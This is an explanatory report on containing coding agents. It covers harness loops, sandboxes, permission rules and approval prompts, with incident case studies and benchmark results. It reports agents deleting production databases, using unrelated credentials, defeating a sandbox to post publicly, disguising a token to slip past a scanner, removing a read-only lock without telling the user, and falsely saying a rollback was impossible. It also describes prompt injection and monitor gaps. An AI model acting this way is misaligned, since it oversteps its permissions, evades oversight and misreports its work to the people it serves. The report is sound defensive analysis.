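# Containing coding agents that run builds, simulations and cloud jobs

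## What does a coding agent run, and what has to be contained?

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, runs commands and acts on the results until it judges the task done. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. Both can run on a developer's machine or a remote server and can work for a long time with nobody watching.

The model only produces text. A separate program turns some of that text into actions on a machine, and those actions often start other programs that neither the model nor the user wrote. Containing a coding agent therefore means limiting what all of that software can do, whatever text the model produces.

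### The agent loop

The harness is the program around the model. It gives the model a set of tools, carries out the model's requests and applies the user's permission rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex.

The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a description of each tool and a few facts about the machine, such as the current directory. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a shell command or editing a file. If the model returns a tool call, the harness performs the action, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

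Codex's shell tool takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, and only the command is required. An agent can do almost anything with a tool like this. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found one, mini-swe-agent, that reads, searches, edits and executes using only a shell tool.

Seven of the 13 agents used the plain cycle of model, tool and result as their main control structure. The agents varied more in where they ran commands. Rombaut classed three (Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode) as having no isolation. Codex used a sandbox, an environment in which something outside the running program, here the operating system, enforces limits on the program's files, network and processes. Five others ran commands in Docker containers. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares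 the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine.

Isolation matters because operating systems grant a process access to files and devices according to the account it runs under. A command that an agent starts in the user's shell runs under the user's account, and so does every program that command starts. The operating system does not distinguish a deletion the user typed from one a model proposed. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's reach in the terminal as "any command you could run". For most developers, that includes reading the access keys in their home directory and pushing code to a shared repository.

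Restricting the harness's other tools does not change this. University of Vermont guidance for Claude Code users describes two paths to the same files: the built-in tools for reading and editing, and the programs that a shell command starts. A control on one path does not automatically cover the other, so a rule that stops the file-reading tool from opening a key file may not stop a Python script from opening it.

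### An example: speeding up a fluid simulator

Suppose a researcher maintains a C++ simulator that computes how air flows around a turbine blade. Before going home, she asks a coding agent to make it faster and to check that the results still agree with the reference cases. If they do, the agent is to start a parameter sweep, which runs the simulation many times with different settings, on graphics processors (GPUs) that her group rents from a cloud provider.

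The agent edits the solver, installs a faster linear-algebra library, compiles the program, runs the tests and submits the sweep. Without containment, each step can reach the following.

| Step | What runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the source | The harness's editing tool | Any file the researcher can write, including the build scripts and the reference results |
| Install the library | The package manager and any install script inside the package | The public internet, her home directory and the access keys in it |
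| Compile | The compiler and every command in the build scripts | The same files, keys and network |
| Run the tests | A program that nobody has read, linked to the new library | The same again, plus shared drives and the machine's memory and disk space |
| Start the sweep | The cloud provider's command-line program, with the group's key | The group's budget, its stored data and, if the key allows it, colleagues' jobs |

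The editing step is the only one whose full effect the researcher can review the next morning. The three steps after it run code, some written by strangers and some by the model. Scanning that code for dangerous operations before it runs is a weak defence. NVIDIA's red team (staff who attack the company's own systems to find faults) reports in *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* that such filters failed in a data-analysis tool it examined. The team concludes that developers should treat model-written code as untrusted and put the limits in the environment where the code runs.

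File permissions don't limit how much the sweep can spend, and the agent can overspend while running only commands the researcher asked for. A sweep over five wind speeds, eight blade angles and four mesh sizes takes 160 runs. If each run takes six hours on a GPU that rents for $3 an hour, the sweep costs $2,880. If the agent sets the mesh spacing to half the intended value, a three-dimensional simulation has eight times as many cells, and many solvers must also halve the time step. Each run then does about 16 times the work, and the bill comes to roughly $46,000 if nobody stops the jobs.

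### Four causes of a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives four reasons an agent might do something harmful, each of which could arise in the simulator task. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user.

An overeager action is a step the agent takes to help with the task without the user's authorisation. For example, if the cloud provider rejects the sweep because the group's key has expired, the agent might search the configuration files, find a key for a different project and submit the jobs with that. Anthropic describes a similar case from its own incident log, in which an agent met an authentication error and began searching for other credentials. These actions are hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile and looks like ordinary problem-solving.

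In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges the blast radius, meaning everything an action could damage if it went wrong. For example, it might clear a scratch directory it thinks is its own and delete a colleague's mesh files. Another case in Anthropic's log applies directly to the sweep. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job on the cluster with the most similar name and tried to delete it without confirming whose it was.

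Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool output that the model takes as an instruction. For example, the new library's documentation might contain a line telling AI agents to send the machine's configuration to a web address. This is possible because the harness, as part of the loop, adds the file's contents to the same prompt as the researcher's request, and the model has to work out from the text which of the two to act on.

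The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. For example, an agent could add a process to the job script so that it keeps running on the rented GPUs for a purpose nobody gave it. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for misalignment.

The line between an overeager agent and a misaligned one is less clear than the list suggests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, mentions models that escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and says that more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions. Unlike the earlier list, it includes the user as a source of harm, since the user may be malicious or careless. If the researcher pastes a stranger's setup instructions into her request and they contain a harmful step, the agent receives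 that step as an instruction from her.

For the design of safeguards, an action often matters more than its cause. A network limit that blocks unknown destinations will stop the agent from uploading the configuration file, whether it is following a planted instruction or being overeager in seeking debugging help. But the limit won't prevent the wrong mesh spacing or the cancelled job, because both use a connection that the sweep needs.

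### Where safeguards act

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. It reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain capabilities and access. Safeguards can address either the likelihood or the damage, and they can act at four points.

One is permission to attempt an action. Before the harness carries out a tool call, it can allow the call, refuse it or ask a person. Course slides from UT Austin phrase this as "When must it ask?" and separate it from "What can it touch?". In the example, the harness could ask before installing the library, but the researcher has gone home. The harness can also stop the loop. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum step counts, cost ceilings and timeouts among the controls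 that production harnesses apply. A limit on the loop does not necessarily stop a job the agent has already submitted, which can keep running and costing money after the agent exits.

Technical limits on a command's effects apply while it runs, so they hold however the agent phrases the command. For example, a sandbox could let a build read the source code, write only to one output directory, and connect only to a single package server. Permission rules are weaker in this respect. Anthropic's documentation warns that its rules for shell commands match the command's text, so they can miss the same program when the agent invokes it in another form.

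Limits on credentials matter most for the sweep. A sandbox on the researcher's workstation cannot control a job once the cloud provider has accepted it. After that, the permissions on the group's key and the provider's quotas determine what can happen. A narrow key might let the agent start jobs in one project, up to a fixed budget, but give it no control over anyone else's jobs. The key can also stay outside the sandbox, where no program inside can copy it. Anthropic does this in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. The user's credentials remain on the host machine, and the agent's virtual machine receives a separate session token that has narrower permissions and can be revoked by the user.

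Detection and recovery deal with whatever the other controls fail to stop. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the researcher could quickly restore the old solver, but could not recover money already spent on GPUs. Anthropic notes that these checkpoints do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. According to Anthropic's glossary, they also miss changes that a shell command makes to a file, unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file.

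Logs can also fail to reveal an attack. Anthropic writes that when an injected instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Stronger isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies evaluating Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

The researcher could also write "never touch other people's jobs" in CLAUDE.md, the project instruction file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session. According to Anthropic's glossary, the file reaches the model as a message in the conversation, so the instruction can influence only the model. The model may well follow it, but if the model still produces a command that cancels a colleague's job, the instruction can't stop that command. The harness checks the command against its permission rules, which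 don't include the instruction. The operating system checks the researcher's account, and the cloud provider checks the key.

Anthropic's documentation draws the same distinction. Permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. The page on memory says the model treats CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration".

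Codex uses both a sandbox and a prompt message describing it. According to Bolin, the harness inserts the message, which includes the folders the agent can write to and whether it has network access. The sandbox would block the same writes without the message, but the model would run into more refusals. If someone kept the message and switched off the sandbox, only the model's compliance would prevent the agent from writing elsewhere on the disk.

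The sandbox also covers only Codex's own shell tool. Users can add tools from other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services, and those programs have to enforce their own limits. If the agent submitted the sweep through an MCP tool, the request would come from outside the sandbox, even though the prompt describes a sandbox.

An agent can also lose instructions during a long run. When a conversation approaches the maximum length the model can process, the harness replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and recommends putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, which the harness reads again from disk. This is most likely to matter in an overnight job, when the researcher is not there to repeat the instructions.

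Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce how often an agent attempts something harmful. But when a rule has to hold, something other than the model must enforce it. Zhou and colleagues describe this as moving constraints out of the prompt and into explicit rules that the harness enforces at run time. For the simulator, the harness could refuse every command that cancels a job. A cloud key without permission to cancel colleagues' jobs would be a stronger safeguard, because it would block the cancellation even if the harness failed to recognise the command.

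## What has gone wrong when nobody reviewed the agent's actions?

Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted the production databases (the live data behind a working service) of three organisations. The Financial Times linked a fourth failure, at Amazon, to an agent, but Amazon disputes the agent's role. Anthropic and OpenAI have also described agents that went beyond what their own employees had asked for. But in at least one case, the owner was watching the session and let the harmful command run.

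### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, an online platform where an agent builds and hosts apps. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

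The agent could do this because it had direct access to production data while working on the app. SaaStr said it had not realised that development and production shared a database. It had also warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change the code. This code freeze seems to have existed only as text in the conversation, with nothing outside the model to enforce it.

Lemkin got the data back. The agent had told him that a rollback was impossible, but he wrote in a later post, reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback worked. Press reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" after seeing empty query results. This is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data, since the agent wrote the explanation afterwards in reply to a question and had also been wrong about the rollback. Replit doesn't dispute the deletion. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called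 it unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and production. In Replit's current design, the agent can read production data through a replica but can't change it.

The second deletion involved Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and its destroy command removes everything on that list. Alexey Grigorev used Terraform to run DataTalks.Club's course platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS). In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes asking Claude Code to move another website to AWS in February 2026. Claude advised him to keep the two sites' infrastructure separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

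The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build a second copy. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old computer that contained the state file for the course platform. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. It then said it would use Terraform's destroy command because that would be cleaner than deleting resources one by one. Grigorev saw the message, thought it sounded logical and did not intervene.

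The command deleted the database, network, servers and automated backups. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows of course answers. AWS support found a snapshot that was not visible in Grigorev's console and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev says the incident was his fault. Nolan (2026) reports the same basic account in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* and notes that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment by publication.

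The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the third deletion to 24 April 2026. An agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, was reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6 when it deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with backups. The agent had run into a credential problem during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted by The Daily WTF, wrote that his company had created the token to manage web domains. He did not know that it could also delete volumes, and said that Railway, the hosting provider, gave no warning of this when it issued the token.

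Railway and Crane agree on what the agent did but emphasise different causes. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, says the programming interface worked as it always had, checking the token and carrying out the request as it would have for an automated deployment script. But he also describes a gap in Railway's safeguards: users who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The company first indicated that it could not recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

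Grigorev and Crane each lost backups in the same operation that deleted their data, and each depended on their provider to recover. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. An automated job also restores a backup to a new database each night and runs a query on it to test whether the backups work, which he had previously only assumed.

### The disputed AWS interruption

The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes that interrupted an AWS service in December 2025. According to The Standard's summary of the report, the interruption lasted 13 hours and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

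Amazon replied that the cause was a user's error and not AI. It says a role, the set of permissions under which someone works, was misconfigured. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second outage entirely false.

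The accounts conflict on how long the interruption lasted and what to blame, but both could be right about the mechanism. Amazon does not address in its published reply whether Kiro deleted the environment. The agent could have made a bad choice that the role should have prevented, which would fit Amazon's remedy of mandatory peer review for production access. Without a detailed technical report, outsiders can't tell whether the engineer approved the change or had turned off the approval step.

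Amazon argues that the same misconfiguration could have caused trouble with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. That is true of how much damage was possible, but not necessarily of how likely it was, because an agent may attempt things that a person in the same role would not. At PocketOS, the token was dangerous before the agent used it, but a person doing a routine task might well have asked a colleague about the credential problem instead of looking for another token.

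### Cases from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's internal incident log includes smaller failures that would probably never have reached the press. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code repository). The agent selected branches on the shared server by a name pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user might have meant only the copies on the local machine. Other agents uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster and attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. The log also includes the attempt to cancel the wrong cluster job.

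Anthropic attributes the branches, the token and the migrations to overeagerness. It has not said how much damage resulted or whether anyone had to repair it, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the log. Ordinary events can trigger this behavior. In one of Anthropic's examples, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

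The most serious of the companies' own cases appears in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI had given some employees access to a model built to work alone for long periods. One of its tasks was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub.

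The sandbox should have blocked the submission, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and opened a request on the public repository. Earlier models had tried the same submission and given up. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Closing the request could not undo the disclosure the way a backup could restore the deleted databases.

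In another task, the model looked for other systems' private solutions on the server that graded the work. A scanner blocked a command because it contained an access token. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner. The scanner missed this because it judged each command separately and by its text.

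OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, so it trained them to remember better, and it added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity, but one is less reassuring than that label suggests. After a resource it had been using disappeared, the model logged in to its user's other machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter other employees' machines. OpenAI gives no counts, so readers cannot calculate the improvement.

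### Causes and missing safeguards

The table sorts these cases by the four causes of harmful actions. Assigning a cause required judgement because the published accounts seldom include a full log and some actions fit more than one cause.

| Case | Most likely cause | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Overeager action | A live database that the agent could not write to |
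| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Unclear, because the accounts conflict | A narrower role, or a second engineer's approval |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Honest mistake about what the state file covered | Deletion protection on the database, or a person reading the list of resources before the destroy command ran |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Overeager action | A token that could change only web domains |
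| Anthropic, shared branches | Overeager action, or a mistake about which branches the user meant | Server rules that refuse branch deletions |
| Anthropic, uploaded token | Overeager action | A token that the agent's commands could not read |
| Anthropic, production migrations | Overeager action | No production credentials in the agent's environment |
| Anthropic, wrong cluster job | Honest mistake | Confirmation of the job's name; separate accounts would protect colleagues' jobs but not the user's others |
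| OpenAI, public GitHub post | Overeager action, close to misalignment | A sandbox without the flaw, or a monitor able to pause the session |

None of these cases involved an attacker. The GitHub post comes closest to prompt injection, because the model put text from the task materials ahead of its user's instruction, but that text was the contest organisers' ordinary rules for entrants. "Overeager" is a mild description of a model that spent an hour defeating the sandbox. The model was still pursuing something like the assigned task, but it did so against both an instruction and a technical barrier, and OpenAI itself calls the actions it replayed "misaligned".

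Most entries in the right-hand column are standard access controls that predate coding agents, and they would have worked even if nobody had predicted what the agent would do. The GitHub post is an exception because a technical limit was in place and failed. Opening a request on GitHub also requires an authorised account, so withholding the account's credentials could have been a second barrier.

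### How often does this happen?

Published incidents don't show how often unreviewed agents cause harm, because they include a few harmful runs but not the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. For example, Anthropic assembled 52 real overeager actions to test its automated approvals, but did not publish the number of sessions they came from. The rate of such actions would be alarming if there were ten thousand sessions, but very low if there were a hundred million.

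The selection of cases is also uneven. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane each wrote publicly about a dramatic loss. A company that quietly restores a database has little reason to announce it, and a user may never notice a deleted branch. But an owner may also blame an agent for a failure that had several causes. Amazon's outages show that even insiders can have trouble counting the failures that involved AI. Nolan reports that CNBC and the Financial Times saw an internal document from early 2026 that cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting Amazon had prepared the document for. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

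The incidents also don't show whether agents are more dangerous than people. Engineers delete production databases too, and a fair comparison would need agents and engineers to do the same work with the same access.

### Measuring overeager actions

Controlled tests can supply the missing denominator, but they use artificial situations, and few exist. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only one paper on the subject.

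*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 harmless tasks in folders containing traps. In one task, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of the production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

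A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap. Fixed rules decide this from the logs and from copies of the files before and after the run, without a language model as judge. The researchers kept a task only if it was possible to finish it without triggering any trap, and only if a scripted cautious agent triggered fewer traps than a scripted overeager one. They disabled the permission checks, so the results describe what agents attempt when nothing stops them. In about 7,500 runs, the average rate was 10.8%. The three models tested in every harness gave these rates:

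| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The harness made a larger difference than the model. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that tends to stop and ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, 74.8% against 69.9%, though the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out. OpenHands may compare less well on an overnight job, because nobody is there to answer its questions.

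Qu and colleagues also ran 76 tasks in Claude Code with and without a paragraph stating the limits of the user's consent. Removing the paragraph raised the overeager rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, a model from another company. The survey quotes the second result as a finding about Claude Code without naming the model. The effect shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when the researchers also varied the tasks in four other ways. A clear statement of scope probably helps, but these results do not establish how much.

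The rates don't directly measure how often agents are overeager in ordinary use, because the researchers put a trap in every folder. They may also be somewhat high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the rules had flagged as overeager were not. All the errors came from one type of trap, which was also among the most frequently triggered. *SNARE* (2026) extends this work to 10,000 runs and adapts its scenarios to draw out overeager behaviour. Adapting them helps find failures but makes the rates even less suitable for estimating everyday risk.

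In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 recorded Claude Code sessions from public projects, cut each one partway through and had another model continue it. A separate language model played the user and simulated the output of the agent's commands, steering the session towards one of three temptations. The tests covered three models and 900 runs.

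How often models overstepped depended heavily on the situation. When the agent's own credential failed and a colleague's was available, models used the colleague's in 1% to 6% of runs. That range may be low because some agents never ran a command that would have revealed the credential. When the user only asked questions, models still changed files in 6% to 31% of runs, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so most often. Some of those changes affected only comments or documentation. When the task required editing a read-only file, models got around the protection in 87% to 94% of runs.

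Part of that figure may come from agents mistaking a read-only file for a simple fault. But in one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified the lock as a deliberate protection, removed it and finished without telling the user. It described each step as a routine repair, so someone skimming the log could easily have missed that it had removed a safeguard.

Lim and Neo then repeated the read-only test with an explicit rule in the project's CLAUDE.md file. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the protection in any run. Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, it first described the rule as a "hard constraint" that it needed to work around.

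## How do permission rules and approval prompts work, and do people read them?

Before a coding agent runs a command, the harness can check it against the user's rules and, if no rule covers it, ask the user. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a second model would approve or block most actions instead, partly because users were approving 97% of prompts. The user's rules still apply in auto mode, with some exceptions, and users who prefer the prompts can switch back to Manual mode.

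### One command, from request to prompt

Suppose the session is in Manual mode, and the agent working on the fluid simulator wants to compile the solver and run a reference case. It asks to run `make solver && ./solver reference`, where `&&` means the second command runs only if the first succeeds.

Claude Code splits the line into its two commands and checks them against the user's deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. If either command matches a deny rule, Claude Code refuses the whole line. If either matches an ask rule, it shows a prompt. Otherwise, the line runs without a prompt only if each command matches an allow rule or belongs to a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`. A specific rule has no priority over a general one, so if the researcher denies every command starting with `aws`, the program that controls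 Amazon's cloud, she can't add an exception for the command that lists files.

No rule matches this command, so Claude Code shows it to her with a short description. She can approve it once, approve it and turn off the prompt for similar commands, switch to auto mode, or refuse. If she refuses and types a reason, the agent reads it and continues. If she refuses without giving a reason, the agent stops.

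The "don't ask again" option may last longer than she expects. For a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file that applies to every later session in that repository. Approvals of file edits expire at the end of the session, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. A rule she saves for one afternoon of debugging could still be in force next year, when an agent is doing other work there.

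The permission mode determines what happens to actions that no rule covers. In acceptEdits mode, the agent can edit, move or delete files in the project folder without asking. In plan mode, it explores the project and writes a proposal, but normally can't edit the source until the user approves. The dontAsk mode blocks any action that would have caused a prompt, which suits unattended jobs.

The bypassPermissions mode skips the prompts, but deny rules still block commands and ask rules still bring up a prompt. By default, Claude Code also stops a few deletions it recognises as catastrophic, such as removing the home directory. Anthropic recommends the mode only inside containers or virtual machines and says it offers "no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions".

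### How Codex and CodeBuddy differ

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox mode, which limits what a command can do, and an approval policy, which sets when Codex must ask for approval. With the usual preset, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but must ask before writing elsewhere or using the network. The line that compiles and tests the solver would therefore run without a prompt unless it needed to do either.

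Codex also has rules for individual commands, which OpenAI's *Rules* labels experimental. They resemble Claude Code's, but an allow rule has a different effect.

| | Claude Code in Manual mode | Codex with its usual preset |
|---|---|---|
| When the user sees a prompt | Before most file edits, shell commands and network requests | When a command needs something outside the sandbox |
| Types of rule | Deny, ask, allow | Forbidden, prompt, allow |
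| Effect of an allow rule | The command runs without a prompt | The command runs without a prompt and outside the sandbox |
| Where a saved approval applies | The current repository | The user's settings for all projects |
| Turning prompts off | bypassPermissions mode | The "never" policy, which keeps the sandbox, or a full-access flag, which removes both |

A careless allow rule in Codex can therefore remove two safeguards at once. Something similar can happen in Claude Code when its sandbox is on. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can by default retry it outside, and an allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt. Users can turn off these retries with a strict setting.

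CodeBuddy, another command-line agent, uses permission rules in much the same form as Claude Code's, and it treats chained commands the same way. According to CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules*, a deny or ask rule applies if any part of the chain matches, while an allow rule applies only if every part matches. This prevents an agent from getting a harmful command approved by putting a harmless one in front of it.

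Some agents have no such system. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agents and found that mini-swe-agent's only built-in safety controls were limits on cost and number of steps. Anyone who runs it must set any other limits outside the agent.

### Why matching a command's text is weak

A rule for shell commands matches the text of a command, but the harm depends on what the command does. For example, a user might try to restrict a download program to one website with a rule that contains the site's address. Anthropic warns that such rules are fragile, because the agent can put the options in another order, store the address in a variable or follow a redirect to a different site. For the same reason, Anthropic also warns that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

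Codex has a related problem with complicated scripts. It splits a chained line into separate commands only when the line consists of plain words and simple connecting symbols. If the script contains variables, wildcards or redirected output, Codex checks the whole script against its rules as a single command. The script then probably matches no allow rule and stays in the sandbox, which is the cautious result. But a rule that forbids a program may also fail to match a script that contains it.

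Allow rules have the opposite problem, because one short rule can cover many actions. The researcher might save any of the rules below for ordinary reasons while working on the simulator.

| What she allows | Why she allows it | What else the agent can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Any command starting with `python` | To plot results | Write a Python program that does anything her account can do, and run it |
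| Any command starting with `make` | To compile the solver | Run any command it adds to the build scripts |
| The package manager's "run" command | To start the project's formatting script | Run any script it adds to the project's configuration file |
| The compiled solver | To check the reference cases | Run whatever code it has just compiled into the solver |

Python runs whatever code it is given, in a file or in the command itself, so permission to run it with any input is permission to run anything. Build tools and package managers have the same effect because they run commands stored in project files, which the agent can usually edit. Allowing only the exact command `make test` doesn't fully solve this, because the agent can change what that command does by editing the build file.

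According to University of Vermont guidance, Claude Code checks its permission rules within its own process, before the tool runs. If it runs `make`, the rules don't apply to the programs that `make` launches, but a sandbox's limits do.

Anthropic considers these broad rules dangerous, so when a user enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside rules that allow any shell command, any use of an interpreter, or a package manager's "run" command. Anthropic explains that otherwise the commands most able to cause damage would never reach the second model. It also acknowledges that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

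Approval prompts share part of this weakness. If the agent submits the parameter sweep with a command that names a settings file, the prompt shows the file's name but not the mesh spacing written in it. The researcher would see the same text for the intended $2,880 sweep and the mistaken $46,000 one, so she could read the prompt carefully and still approve the wrong sweep.

### What users do with prompts

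In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its August figure was 97%. The company does not say whether both figures cover the same kinds of users and prompts, so the increase doesn't show that people became less careful.

A high approval rate also doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Most commands from a coding agent are safe, so even a user who read every one would approve most of them. Anthropic acknowledges this but considers a 97% approval rate high enough to suggest that many users click by reflex. It compares the 3% rejection rate for individual actions with 39% for plans. The higher rate suggests that people do engage with plans, but a user may reject a plan because it would take too long or because she prefers another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people notice danger.

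Approval fatigue is the decline in attention of people who have to approve many actions. Anthropic says that prompts can demand dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. At 200 prompts a day, spending 15 seconds on each would take 50 minutes. Many users avoid the cost by turning prompts off:

- Some 25% of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode.
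- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand.
- Some 62% of users had either used bypassPermissions or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules that are nearly equivalent. It does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a handwritten rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost half of users have effectively approved everything in advance; otherwise, about a quarter have. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

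*Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's guide to his own Claude Code settings, shows how this happens. He allows every shell command, which he notes includes deployments to production. He relies on "workflow discipline rather than permission rules", meaning that Claude Code doesn't deploy unless he asks. If the model misunderstands a request and deploys, nothing will block it unless the deployment tool has limits of its own. He suggests that readers who want a deny rule add one for the usual deployment command, which would at least prevent the most likely form of this mistake.

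### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people notice a dangerous prompt, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was about.

Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

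The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. It follows that both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
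| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A human check would have been most useful for the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but testers refused only about 5% of them. Requiring approval from these inattentive testers as well as auto mode for every command would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but Anthropic doesn't say how the study chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

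Chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, but it's less clear how well the result applies to developers at work. The testers had no code, data or money of their own at risk, and they might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. People may be more careful with their own production database, though Grigorev had his own database at stake when he let the destroy command run.

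The planted commands may also have been easier to recognise than real ones, because they were clearly dangerous and had replaced whatever the agent was trying to run. An overeager agent's harmful command usually follows from its earlier work, as it did at PocketOS. The study therefore doesn't show that auto mode would stop 89% of harmful actions in ordinary use.

The study also lacks a count of the harmless commands that each side refused. A system that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test, so the 89% means little without a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic has measured elsewhere. The testers' score is also hard to interpret without this count, because some of the 143 may have refused for reasons unrelated to danger.

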